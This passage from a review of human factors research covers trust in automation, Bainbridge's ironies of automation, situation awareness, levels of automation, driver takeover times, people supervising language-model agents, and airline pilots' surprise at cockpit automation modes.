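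Parasuraman and his colleagues got the same pattern when they repeated the work with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, which addresses the objections that the participants were inexperienced or that the machines failed unrealistically often. Parasuraman and Riley also list the consistency of the automation among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. This is plausible, because people have little reason to keep checking a machine whose success rate doesn't change.

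There is only poor evidence that a trusting personality makes operators complacent. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a complacency scale to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures and people with low scores only 18.7%. Lee and See compare this with research on trust between people, in which trusting individuals were better at predicting who deserved trust. They suggest that trusting people may adjust more readily to how good a machine is, but say this needs more research.

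Researchers also disagree about whether missing failures is always a mistake. Moray argued that operators may be balancing the time checking takes against the chance of a failure. Suppose a check takes five seconds and finds a failure once in 200 times. Finding each failure then takes an average of 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. If a missed failure takes ten minutes to fix, a worker who checks every case wastes time. If a missed failure could injure someone, she should check anyway.

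Moray's argument implies that researchers cannot infer excessive trust from missed failures alone. They also need to know how much time and effort the checks would have taken and how much harm the failures could have caused. Designers are still responsible for making checks slow, since faster checks would make it worthwhile for operators to look more often.

One way to help people notice automation failures is to have them do the task manually for a while. In a flight simulation, participants monitored an automated engine display while tracking a target and managing fuel. Some of them did the engine monitoring manually for 10 minutes, and they were substantially better at detecting failures afterwards. This gives up some of the convenience of automation, but much less than turning it off.

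### Knowing how a machine fails

Telling people how a machine can fail may reduce both disuse and misuse. Lee and See cite evidence that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. In another study, pilots had an aid that predicted aircraft paths but was only partly reliable. Knowing it could be wrong helped them divide their attention appropriately between its predictions and the raw data. People who expect a machine to be perfect may reject it when they discover its flaws.

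Such knowledge is most useful when it includes which cases the machine gets wrong. Suppose the inspector's aid judges 85 of 100 parts correctly, and all 15 errors are among the 20 shiny parts. If she knows this, she can let the aid sort the 80 dull parts and inspect the shiny ones herself. At her usual success rate, she and the aid will make 4 errors in total, all on shiny parts. An aid that is right 90% of the time, but whose errors follow no pattern she can recognise, would make 10 errors.

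Lee and See describe a trade-off between trustworthy automation, which performs well, and trustable automation, which people can understand well enough to rely on appropriately. A less capable machine can sometimes give the better result if its failures follow a pattern that people can learn. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) likewise describe a view of trust in which the first stage is forming an accurate mental model of the system.

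People will also act on inaccurate information. They tend to respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but in one experiment, gossip suggesting that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this effect. Quicker responses might save lives if the next alarm is real, but the gossip also made people's understanding of the system less accurate. An explanation can make users more willing to rely on a machine without making their trust more appropriate, so researchers also have to test whether users still reject the machine's wrong answers.

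### Approving a language model's plans

Agents built on language models can write out a plan before they act. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people can use such plans to decide when to trust an agent. They gave 248 people a simulated assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that stronger ones have since replaced. The assistant wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as it happened, some could do both, and some could only watch.

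Participants had to answer yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table gives the results for the 63 people who could only watch.

| Task | Plan had a flaw | Trusted the plan | Outcome was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Yes | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Yes | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Yes | 90% | 44% |
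| Set and change an alarm | No | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | No | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | No | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94% while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. Lee and See call this poor resolution. The currency exchange plan put both transactions into a single step, but the assistant performed only one action per step, so it missed one of them. The trip plan was sound, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request.

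He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. By that measure, 3% to 27% of people judged the flawed plans correctly, depending on the task and the group, compared with 75% to 97% for the sound plans. The measure makes people look a little worse than they were on the credit card task, because trusting the flawed plan counted as wrong even though it worked 78% of the time. It makes them look better than they were on the Japan task, where trusting the sound plan counted as right even though it nearly always ended badly. The currency task is the clearest evidence that people can trust a bad plan, because its flawed plan never worked unless someone changed it.

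He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by seeming plausible. Every plan had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement. A neat layout is easier to judge than whether the assistant can perform two transactions in one step, but it is a poor guide to whether a plan will work. Lee and See had earlier described evidence that a website's surface features, such as a balanced layout, affect how much people trust it.

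Letting people intervene did not make their trust better calibrated, though it helped with some tasks. When people could correct the assistant's actions during the trip planning, the success rate rose from about 6% to 23%. Among people who could edit the plan for the currency exchanges, 10% to 13% got a correct outcome. But some people spoiled good plans. The alarm task succeeded 89% to 95% of the time when nobody could edit the plan, and 75% to 82% of the time when people could.

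People who could intervene in a stage were less confident about that stage than people who only watched, and editing plans made the work more frustrating and mentally demanding. In the forecasting experiment, by contrast, people who could adjust a model's numbers were more satisfied. Checking a plan with many steps takes more work than adjusting a number. Some participants asked for an undo function, which would have made editing plans less risky.

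The watchers' higher confidence was not well founded, since the assistant completed only 54% of their tasks correctly. People who could do everything achieved 56%, not significantly better, so they took on more work and worry for little gain. They had more actual control than the watchers but often did not know when to use it. A current model would probably write fewer flawed plans, but if the findings on complacency apply here, people may check them less carefully as flaws become rarer.

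### Anxious disuse and comfortable over-reliance

Lee and See report that some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers when they were introduced, roughly as Shneiderman expected. One worker told the researcher Shoshana Zuboff that he used to judge a boiler by its sounds and the colour of the fire, and that he felt "uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells". His discomfort came from losing information he knew how to use. This is close to Shneiderman's mechanism, although the computer had not done anything unexpected.

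The people who trusted the currency plan also had a poor idea of what the machine would do, but the plan gave them no reason to notice. An opaque system can therefore make people uneasy if they realise they don't understand it, or leave them too comfortable if they don't realise this. If designers only make the system more reassuring, they may reduce disuse by the uneasy users but increase misuse by the comfortable ones.

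Unease might help people judge when to trust a machine. Lee and See argue that trust is partly a feeling, and cite a gambling experiment in which people showed a bodily stress response and began to avoid risky choices before they could recognise them as risky. Patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion did worse. If people respond to machines in the same way, unease would be most useful when they felt it only about machines that were likely to fail. But gambling is very different from supervising a pump, and feeling uneasy about every machine would not help people tell which ones were likely to fail.

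The data from He and colleagues offer only a weak test of this idea. People who saw more risk in a task were less likely to trust the plan, and perceived risk was slightly higher when the plan was worse. But people in a pilot study had rated the three tasks with flawed plans as the riskiest, and two of those tasks involved money. Participants may have worried about the money without noticing anything wrong with the plan. One participant reported being "slightly nervous" about leaving the success of their plans to AI, but also found the assistant helpful.

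A low trust rating in the pasteurisation plant is just as hard to interpret, since an operator may distrust a pump out of fear or because she has calmly concluded that it is broken. Measuring anxiety separately would help show which of the two led her to switch to manual control.

The stakes were also very low. He and colleagues paid a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result, so a participant who let the assistant mishandle an exchange of 10,000 euros lost at most £0.10. Participants risking their own money might have read the plan more carefully or refused to use the assistant at all. The experiment cannot show which they would have done, and the two responses would have opposite effects on how much people rely on such agents.

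Short sessions also leave out much of what shapes trust at work. Lee and See warn that reputation, procedures and long experience influence people's judgements, so laboratory results may not carry over to real operations. A participant in a simulated plant has no colleagues to tell her that the pump always fails in winter, and no manager to blame her for turning it off. A few hours also cannot reproduce the effect of years without a fault, after which an operator may check less often and be out of practice at running the plant by hand.

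## Experiments on awareness and taking over

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made operators' loss of practice part of a larger argument. She wrote mainly about process plants, and used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what people might expect. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. This leaves operators to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, and to monitor the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

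### Why the backup is poorly prepared

Taking over requires skill at the controls. When experienced operators change a plant's output by hand, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while beginners make it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may handle the plant like a beginner. If the output starts to swing, she can't easily tell whether a fault in the plant or her own corrections are causing it. Since she takes over only when something has gone wrong, she probably needs more skill than usual.

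The operator's knowledge of the plant fades too. To deal with an unfamiliar fault, she has to work out a new plan from what she knows about how the plant behaves, but people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace experience. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

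The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once has no time for this and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean.

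Even an alert operator may be unable to check a computer's decisions as they happen, because the computer can consider more variables than she can, and do it faster. She can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator's judgement is a poor way to check it.

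Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A plant that is cheap and simple to shut down should shut itself down after a failure. An aircraft in flight cannot do this, so its crew needs well-practised responses that give them time to think. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to correct. Instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

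Bainbridge thought a job that was both very boring and very responsible was one of the worst kinds, and she knew of a plant where the operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were present. She also described a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues, in which operators of more controllable processes reported less stress and better health, whether the control was manual or came from adequate automatic equipment. This correlation doesn't show that control made the operators healthier, but it suggests that automation need not be stressful if it keeps the process under control.

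### Evidence for the ironies

Experiments support some parts of Bainbridge's argument better than others. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, cites Wickens and Kessel's finding that people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. This supports her view that monitoring a system is a poor substitute for controlling it.

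*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) summarises a simulator study in which 18 airline pilots reported that 21% of their thoughts were unrelated to the task when the flight went as planned, and 7% when it didn't. The pilots evidently paid more attention once something went wrong, but this would not help with a fault they hadn't yet noticed.

The evidence on whether automation weakens pilots' hand-flying skills is mixed. Among 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, hand-flying and instrument scanning held up well, but the pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight management computer and recognising failures without automatic help. A study of 110 professional pilots, based on instructors' ratings, found weaker manual flying among those who used automation. The simulator study suggests that training pilots only to handle the controls would miss part of the problem.

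### Three levels of awareness

Bainbridge's operator doesn't know enough about what the plant is doing when the alarm sounds. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, divides situation awareness into perceiving (level 1), understanding (level 2) and anticipating (level 3). For example, the operator of a milk plant may see that the temperature is 80 degrees, realise that it is high because a pump has slowed, and expect to lose the batch unless she acts. A pilot's situation awareness also includes knowing which mode the autopilot is in.

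The three levels matter because people can fail at one and succeed at another. An operator who reads the temperature correctly but mistakenly thinks 80 degrees is normal needs a display that marks the safe range rather than a larger thermometer.

To measure awareness with Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, an experimenter stops a simulation at random moments, hides the displays and asks the participant questions about all three levels of awareness. The experimenter then scores the answers against what was happening in the simulation. This is better than asking people how aware they feel, because someone who has missed a fault doesn't know she has missed it.

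The method also depends on memory. An operator who can find a pressure reading in half a second has no need to memorise it, but would get the question wrong once the display was hidden. Bainbridge thought that experienced operators carry predictions and decisions in their heads rather than raw readings. If so, questions about level 1 may make experts look less aware than they are, while questions about levels 2 and 3 should be fairer to them. The method also needs a simulation that the researcher can stop, so it can't be used during a real flight. According to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), testers of new systems have no single standard measure of awareness, even though their requirements often include maintaining or improving it.

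### When the expert system fails

Endsley and Kiris used these ideas in a 1995 experiment on navigation. Participants had help from an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field, and the experiment varied how much it did. Gawron lists the five levels:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Decides and acts |
| Decision support | Suggests | Decides and acts |
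| Consensual AI | Decides and acts | Agrees first |
| Monitored AI | Decides and acts | Can veto |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | Nothing |

The expert system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. They responded correctly most often after manual control and least often after full automation. Those with lower awareness also took longer to decide after the failure. Keeping some control over decisions reduced the loss of awareness.

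The loss was in level 2 awareness, as people who had used the automated system still perceived the information but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris thought this was because these people had processed the information passively, without having to use it for a decision. That fits Bainbridge's remark about operators who write down numbers without noticing them. It also suggests that showing a passive user more data may not help much.

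The experiment does not prove that low awareness caused the slow decisions. Raising automation changed both awareness and decision speed, so the two could have changed together for another reason, such as people being out of practice at making the decision. The same problem applies to the time estimates and ratings of agency in the simulated flight experiment. A better test would be to improve people's awareness without changing what they do by hand, and measure whether they recover faster.

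### Dividing one task into four jobs

The five levels treat deciding and acting almost as a single job. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) uses a finer scheme with four jobs: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The scheme has ten levels, and these five show the main differences.

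| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty students tried the levels in a simulation in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen. The students gained points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of these, Kaber and Endsley froze the screen three times to measure awareness. In the other two, they simulated automation failures by giving the student manual control three times,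 for a minute each time.

Students dealt with the most boxes when they planned by themselves and the computer helped carry out the plan, and with fewer when the computer also helped generate strategies. Bainbridge had described a similar result from Ephrath, in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too. People who edited a language model's plans also found the work more demanding. Advice takes time to read, so it helps only if it saves more time than that.

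Students let the most boxes reach the centre when they worked manually, with no help. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that automating the carrying out of a plan improved normal performance but made recovery from automation failures harder.

These failures were easier than real ones. In a presentation on automation, Endsley distinguished detecting that a system has failed from understanding its state. The students received control when the automation stopped, so the trials mainly tested what they could do next, not whether they would have noticed a hidden fault. They also took over three times in ten minutes, whereas a plant operator may wait years to do so.

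### The trade-off between routine work and failures

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed classifying automation by stage and level. Automation can acquire information, analyse it, select an action or carry one out, each to a greater or lesser degree. Gawron gives their ten levels for decisions and actions, which closely resemble the older list that Shneiderman criticised.

Which stages a program automates can affect whether people check its work. A payments program, for example, might collect the month's invoices, flag two as possible duplicates, recommend paying only one of them, or cancel the second payment. A clerk who gets only the flag has to look at both invoices to decide what to do. If the program cancels payments itself, she may not look at any invoice until a supplier complains.

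In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. More automation improved performance and tended to reduce workload as long as it worked. When it failed, people who had been using more automation performed worse and had lower situation awareness. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

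Endsley described a related "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As engineers make systems more autonomous and reliable, failures become rarer, but operators become less aware of what is happening and less likely to be able to take over when one occurs.

Despite this trade-off, more automation can be better when failures are rare and do little harm. Suppose a higher level of automation saves a clerk one minute on each routine invoice but adds an hour to the time she needs to fix each failure. She saves time overall if fewer than one invoice in 61 leads to a failure. For reactor supervision, time saved is the wrong measure, and even one failure in a million cases may be too many.

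### Whether the trade-off appears in complex work

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubted that levels of automation were useful for thinking about design. In a response to David Kaber, they described the frameworks as "abstractions suffering a crisis of confidence" and argued that his remedies could not restore that confidence. In 2020 they published a test of the trade-off with professional operators in a realistic process control simulation. They did not find the trade-off, and concluded that results from simpler laboratory tasks might not apply to complex work.

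Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. They objected to the type of automation it used and to the way it measured awareness. They also pointed out that it did not measure routine performance, so it could not show both sides of a trade-off. They thought that it might have had too few participants to detect an effect, and that the operators' own ratings supported the trade-off.

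The reply is convincing about this one study, because finding no effect in a small sample is weak evidence that none exists. But it does not show that the trade-off is as large in a control room as among students eliminating coloured boxes. Professional operators have training, colleagues, procedures and alarms, which Bainbridge recommended. If these work, the trade-off might be small in a well-run control room even though automation would cause it elsewhere. To test this, researchers would have to vary the training or the alarms as well as the automation.

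### Does low awareness explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel had made a more basic objection in 2004. They called situation awareness and complacency "folk models", everyday labels that seem to explain an error but only give it another name. For example, an investigator might write that a crew missed a failing pump because they had lost situation awareness. If the only evidence of lost awareness is that they missed the pump, the explanation is circular. It is also impossible to refute, because by this reasoning anyone who misses something has lost awareness.

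Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure awareness, workload and trust separately from performance, and that a large body of experiments supports all three concepts. A person can fully understand a situation and still choose badly, or misunderstand it and choose well by luck. The three researchers also argued that the claims are falsifiable. For example, a new display that raised people's awareness scores but never helped them respond to a failure would count against the theory.

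The freeze method avoids the circularity because it can measure awareness before anyone makes an error. Endsley and Kiris measured awareness and decision time separately, so they could have found that the two were unrelated. Accident investigators usually have no such measurement of awareness. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism therefore applies more strongly to how people use these terms after an accident than to the experiments. To call an operator complacent, an investigator also needs a standard for how often the operator should have checked, as Moray argued; otherwise the term only expresses disapproval.

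In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea to their own field. They argue that specialists treat people as unreliable components and try to make them more uniform through training, procedures, design and automation. But designers can't foresee every situation, and most systems work only because people adapt. In a study of heart operations, anaesthetists' teams found that new monitoring equipment did not show what they needed, so they reconfigured the screen before each operation and came to call the result the "normal" screen.

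This adds to Bainbridge's picture, in which the operator mostly waits for a failure. The anaesthetists' teams were improving the system during ordinary work, and so were using their knowledge of it. A design that prevents such adjustments may make operators more consistent but less able to cope with surprises. Some adjustments are mistakes, however, and Hollnagel and Dekker accept that organisations have to keep the variation within limits.

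### How long drivers take to resume control

When an automated car reaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues a takeover request, and researchers time how long the driver takes to respond. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues found an average response time of about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for different groups of drivers ranged from less than a second to almost 20 seconds.

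Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were faster when the takeover request came as a sound or vibration than when it was only visual. Drivers who were holding a device such as a phone, or doing another task that required them to look away, took longer to respond.

An average takeover time of 2.7 seconds is not a safe allowance. A driver with half a minute of warning can finish a sentence before taking the wheel, which lengthens her takeover time without making her driving worse. In an emergency, she may grab the wheel within a second, before she understands what is in front of her. The effect of practice is also a problem for designers, because study participants may face several takeovers in an hour, while a car owner might have her first after months of uneventful driving.

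Drivers also need time to regain control after touching the wheel. In a paper for a vehicle safety conference, Schwarz cites data suggesting that after a high level of automation, drivers may need about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds before their control is fully stable. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels 90 metres in 2.7 seconds, 500 metres in 15 seconds and more than 1.3 kilometres in 40 seconds. A company that quotes only the 2.7-second figure could make its car seem much easier to take over than it is.

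Bainbridge's distinctions help explain the gap. A driver can put her hands on the wheel at once, but she needs time to find out where the other cars are and what they are about to do. The car can help by alerting her earlier, or by slowing down or stopping by itself if she doesn't respond. Stopping is the road equivalent of an automatic shutdown, though a stationary car on a motorway is also dangerous. These figures don't measure how anxious drivers were, and a calm driver may be slower because she sees no reason to hurry.

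### Waiting for an agent to finish

People who delegate office work to software agents now face a milder version of the same problem. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (October 2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues studied what people do while an agent works for one to several minutes. They first interviewed 12 regular users at a large technology company. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the running record of the agent's reasoning hard to follow. One user without a technical background couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it."

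Watching the agent did not always work, even for the simplest purpose of noticing when it had finished. One person said they missed that moment all the time, despite watching for it. The waits were far shorter than the half hour after which attention fails in vigilance studies, so tiredness was probably not the main problem. People had trouble picking out what mattered, or had gone to do something else.

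The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's window. It lists choices the agent made that the user did not specify, suggests ideas to explore, and answers questions about the work so far. It cannot change the work. If someone asks for a tool to plan a shared meal, for instance, the agent may invent a formula for how many dishes the guests should bring. Sidecar can point out the formula while the agent is still writing the rest of the tool.

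Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and one without it. Half made short promotional videos, and half built small web applications. Pu and colleagues recorded 119 waits, and the median wait was a little over a minute in both conditions.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Share of waiting time spent in other tabs | 35% | 13% |
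| Feeling involved in what the AI was doing (median, 1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented (median, 1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six of the 16 participants said that Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One realised partway through that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted, and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same person had not understood what the agent was doing until they saw the finished screen. In Endsley's terms, people could perceive the agent's reasoning in the full record, but the short list made it easier to understand.

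Several participants also noticed gaps in their instructions when they realised that the agent had made choices they had never thought about. This differs from the surprises in a milk plant, where the operator knows what she wants and the pump fails to do it. A person who asks an agent for a web page may not know what she wants until she sees what the agent chose, so she has no fixed standard to check its work against.

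Not everyone wanted to know about every choice. One designer without a coding background saw real gaps in an algorithm but considered them irrelevant because she had deliberately left such things to the agent. She would have preferred to hear where it got the spacing and the font. Her preference is reasonable if the algorithm's mistakes are harmless or show up in the result, but otherwise she could approve a good-looking page that does the wrong thing.

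The study measured attention and opinions better than awareness. Pu and colleagues did not stop the agent to ask people what it had decided, or count how many unwanted decisions people missed in each condition. The six discoveries therefore don't show whether Sidecar users caught most of the agent's unwanted choices or only a few. Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their engagement, and each session lasted about an hour, with little at stake. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the list of decisions from that of having a chat window for the user's own ideas.

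The Sidecar study also did not include an anxiety scale. One participant said that checking messages and shopping during the waits felt productive but added up to "stress or noise". Sidecar made people feel less scattered but doubled the median rating of mental demand, so we can't assume that more involvement is always more comfortable. Some of the extra effort went into useful thinking about the task, and some went into working out how Sidecar's suggestions related to what the agent was doing.

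Many participants said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code the agent was writing. That makes sense if Sidecar's list of decisions is accurate, but Sidecar relies on its own language model, which can miss a decision or describe it wrongly. Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm stops working applies here too, because a user who reads only the list can't easily tell what is missing.

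## Surveys, training observations and simulator tests of airline pilots

Airline pilots were supervising automation with passengers on board years before office workers had agents to supervise. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) describe three studies of how cockpit automation surprised pilots. They surveyed pilots, observed others in training, and then tested 20 pilots in a simulator, using situations that the first two studies suggested would be hard.

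### How the automation flies a route

The flight management system in the Boeing 737-300 can follow a planned route from shortly after take-off until landing. The pilots type the route into a keyboard unit as a series of targets, such as points to pass and altitudes to reach. They switch on one mode to follow the route horizontally and another to follow it vertically. If an air traffic controller asks for a sudden change, the pilots can use knobs on a separate panel to set a single heading, speed, altitude or rate of climb, and select a simpler mode that holds it. Small labels on the main display show which modes are active.

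The system also changes mode on its own. For example, when a climb reaches its target altitude, the system switches to a mode that holds that altitude. If the pilots set too steep a climb or descent and the airspeed leaves its safe range, the system switches to a mode that restores the speed. This can sharply change how fast the aircraft climbs or descends. Analysts can map these mode changes mathematically, but Sarter and Woods wanted to know how pilots understood them.

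### What pilots reported

Earl Wiener surveyed volunteer Boeing 757 pilots about the aircraft's automation. Among those with more than a year's experience on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% that there were still modes and features they did not understand.

Sarter and Woods sent the same two statements to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. The table shows how many agreed and compares pilots who had flown another "glass cockpit" (one with computer screens and a similar degree of automation) to those who had not.

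| | Automation still surprises me | There are modes I don't understand |
|---|---|---|
| All 135 pilots | 67% | 45% |
| No earlier glass cockpit (104 pilots) | 72% | 54% |
| Earlier glass cockpit (19 pilots) | 42% | 11% |

Familiarity seems to help, though 19 pilots is a small group. The overall percentages are less certain than they look because only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to describe had more reason to reply. About 90 pilots said they were still surprised, so the true figure for the airline could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the pilots who didn't reply would have agreed, to 95%, if all of them would have.

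The incidents the pilots described are the more useful part of the survey, because they show what can happen even if nobody knows how often it does. Twenty-eight reports were about mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Another 38 were about how the system calculates and follows a vertical path, which many pilots could not picture. In one case, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller held them at 29,000 and they did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have started, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. Once they got it to descend, it did so at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

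In a further 54 reports, pilots had trouble getting the computer to accept what they typed. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, and an entry that worked in one could fail in another. The computer displayed "Invalid Entry" without indicating what was wrong. Pilots often met this problem when they were short of time, and in some cases it contributed to flying at the wrong altitude. They knew what they wanted the computer to do but could not enter the instruction, which is a loss of actual control even though the automation had not acted on its own.

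### Pilots in training

Sarter then watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300, over 15 simulator sessions of three hours each. The pilots were experienced, but many were new to this kind of cockpit. They learned the basics quickly, and almost all their trouble with entering data or finding the right page came in the first three of the six kinds of session she observed.

In the later sessions, pilots had trouble understanding how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttle does during a normal take-off but be unable to use that knowledge when asked about an aborted one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. The training encouraged it to some extent by teaching "recipes", sequences of steps that produce the right result even if the pilot doesn't know why they work.

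Six of the ten crews paired a pilot who had flown a glass cockpit with one who had not. The experienced pilot often had to wait while the other asked about basics. The newcomer sometimes kept questions to himself because he felt he was slowing things down, and an instructor could mistake his silence for understanding.

### Aborting a take-off at 40 knots

For the third study, 20 airline pilots each flew a simulated trip of about 60 minutes from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in regular airline service, and six were about to finish training. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer recorded what each pilot did and said.

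Just before departure, the pilots had to say how they would abort the take-off at 40 knots. The answer depends on the autothrottle, which pushes the throttle levers forward to take-off power at the start of the run. At 64 knots it stops controlling the levers, and the pilot can set them by hand. Below that speed, if the pilot pulls the levers back, the autothrottle pushes them forward again unless she disconnects it.

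Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. They said they would pull the throttles back, use reverse thrust and brake. When Sarter and Woods asked whether they would disconnect it, three realised their mistake, and two were unsure but said they would hold the levers back by hand "just in case". The other four had included the step, but one of them thought it was standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it.

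A pilot who forgot to disconnect the autothrottle might still stop safely by holding the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubted that someone who did not expect the levers to move would be ready to do this. But the pilots were only describing an aborted take-off. In a real one, they might have felt the levers move and reacted. Their answers are good evidence of a gap in their knowledge, but do not show that 16 of them would have failed to stop.

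The sample was also small. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the step. If they had been chosen at random, that result would be consistent with a rate of about 58% to 92% among all such pilots. They were volunteers from one airline, so the uncertainty is greater, but it seems unlikely that the mistake was rare.

### Getting out of approach mode

An aircraft lines up with the runway by following one radio beam, the localiser, and descends at the right angle by following another, the glideslope. In approach mode, the automation locks on to both. The pilots had to say how they would leave the mode after this point if a controller told them to turn and change altitude because of other traffic.

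Pilots could do it in three ways: press the go-around buttons on the throttles, switch off the autopilot and both sets of guidance bars, or retune a radio. Only three pilots knew all three ways, and seven knew none. Sarter and Woods also report how many pilots suggested a method that would not work, but they give the number as seven in the results and 14 in the discussion.

Six pilots thought they could press the approach button again to switch the mode off. Five expected to leave it by choosing another mode for climbing, descending or staying level. Both guesses were reasonable, since a designer could have made either method work.

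One of the survey reports describes the same problem in a real flight. A controller told a crew on their final descent to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees. The crew selected the altitude-hold and heading modes, but neither would engage, so they turned off all the automatic flight systems. They regained control, but had to manage without automation at a low altitude and with little time. An off switch alone may leave a user with too much to do at once.

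### A warning that consisted of something missing

The experimenters cut off the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope marker and the guidance bars vanished from the main display, while the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. The only warning flag was on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time them.

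When asked what the loss meant, 54% gave the right answer. Only 15% knew how the consequences would differ below 1,500 feet. The 54% figure cannot come from all 20 pilots, but both percentages fit a group of 13, so some pilots probably did not answer these questions.

Sarter and Woods concluded that removing information from the display is a poor way to indicate a fault. Bainbridge had wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but this system's failure was easy to miss. A person can easily see that a needle is in the wrong place, but can only notice a missing item by remembering that it should be there.

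### What experience improved

The 14 experienced pilots were better than the six trainees at some ordinary tasks. Five trainees entered a new target and forgot to switch on the mode that would use it at least once, compared with two experienced pilots. The experienced pilots had also learned when to use less automation. When asked to join a radio track soon after take-off, 13 of them used the simple panel, which let them keep their eyes up, while five trainees preferred to program the computer.

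Practice taught pilots to choose how much automation to use, which is encouraging for people who worry that automation takes control away. But Sarter and Woods found clear differences between the groups on only three of the scenario's tasks, which did not include the aborted take-off. Pilots seldom abort a take-off, so flying more often teaches them little about what the autothrottle will do when they abort one.

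A later study, from 2017, supports the same conclusion. In it, 202 airline pilots tried to explain five cases of unexpected automation behaviour. Between 19% and 86% gave a complete and correct explanation, depending on the case, and their success was unrelated to how much they had flown. Experience may make surprises less frequent, as the survey suggests, without making pilots better at explaining them.

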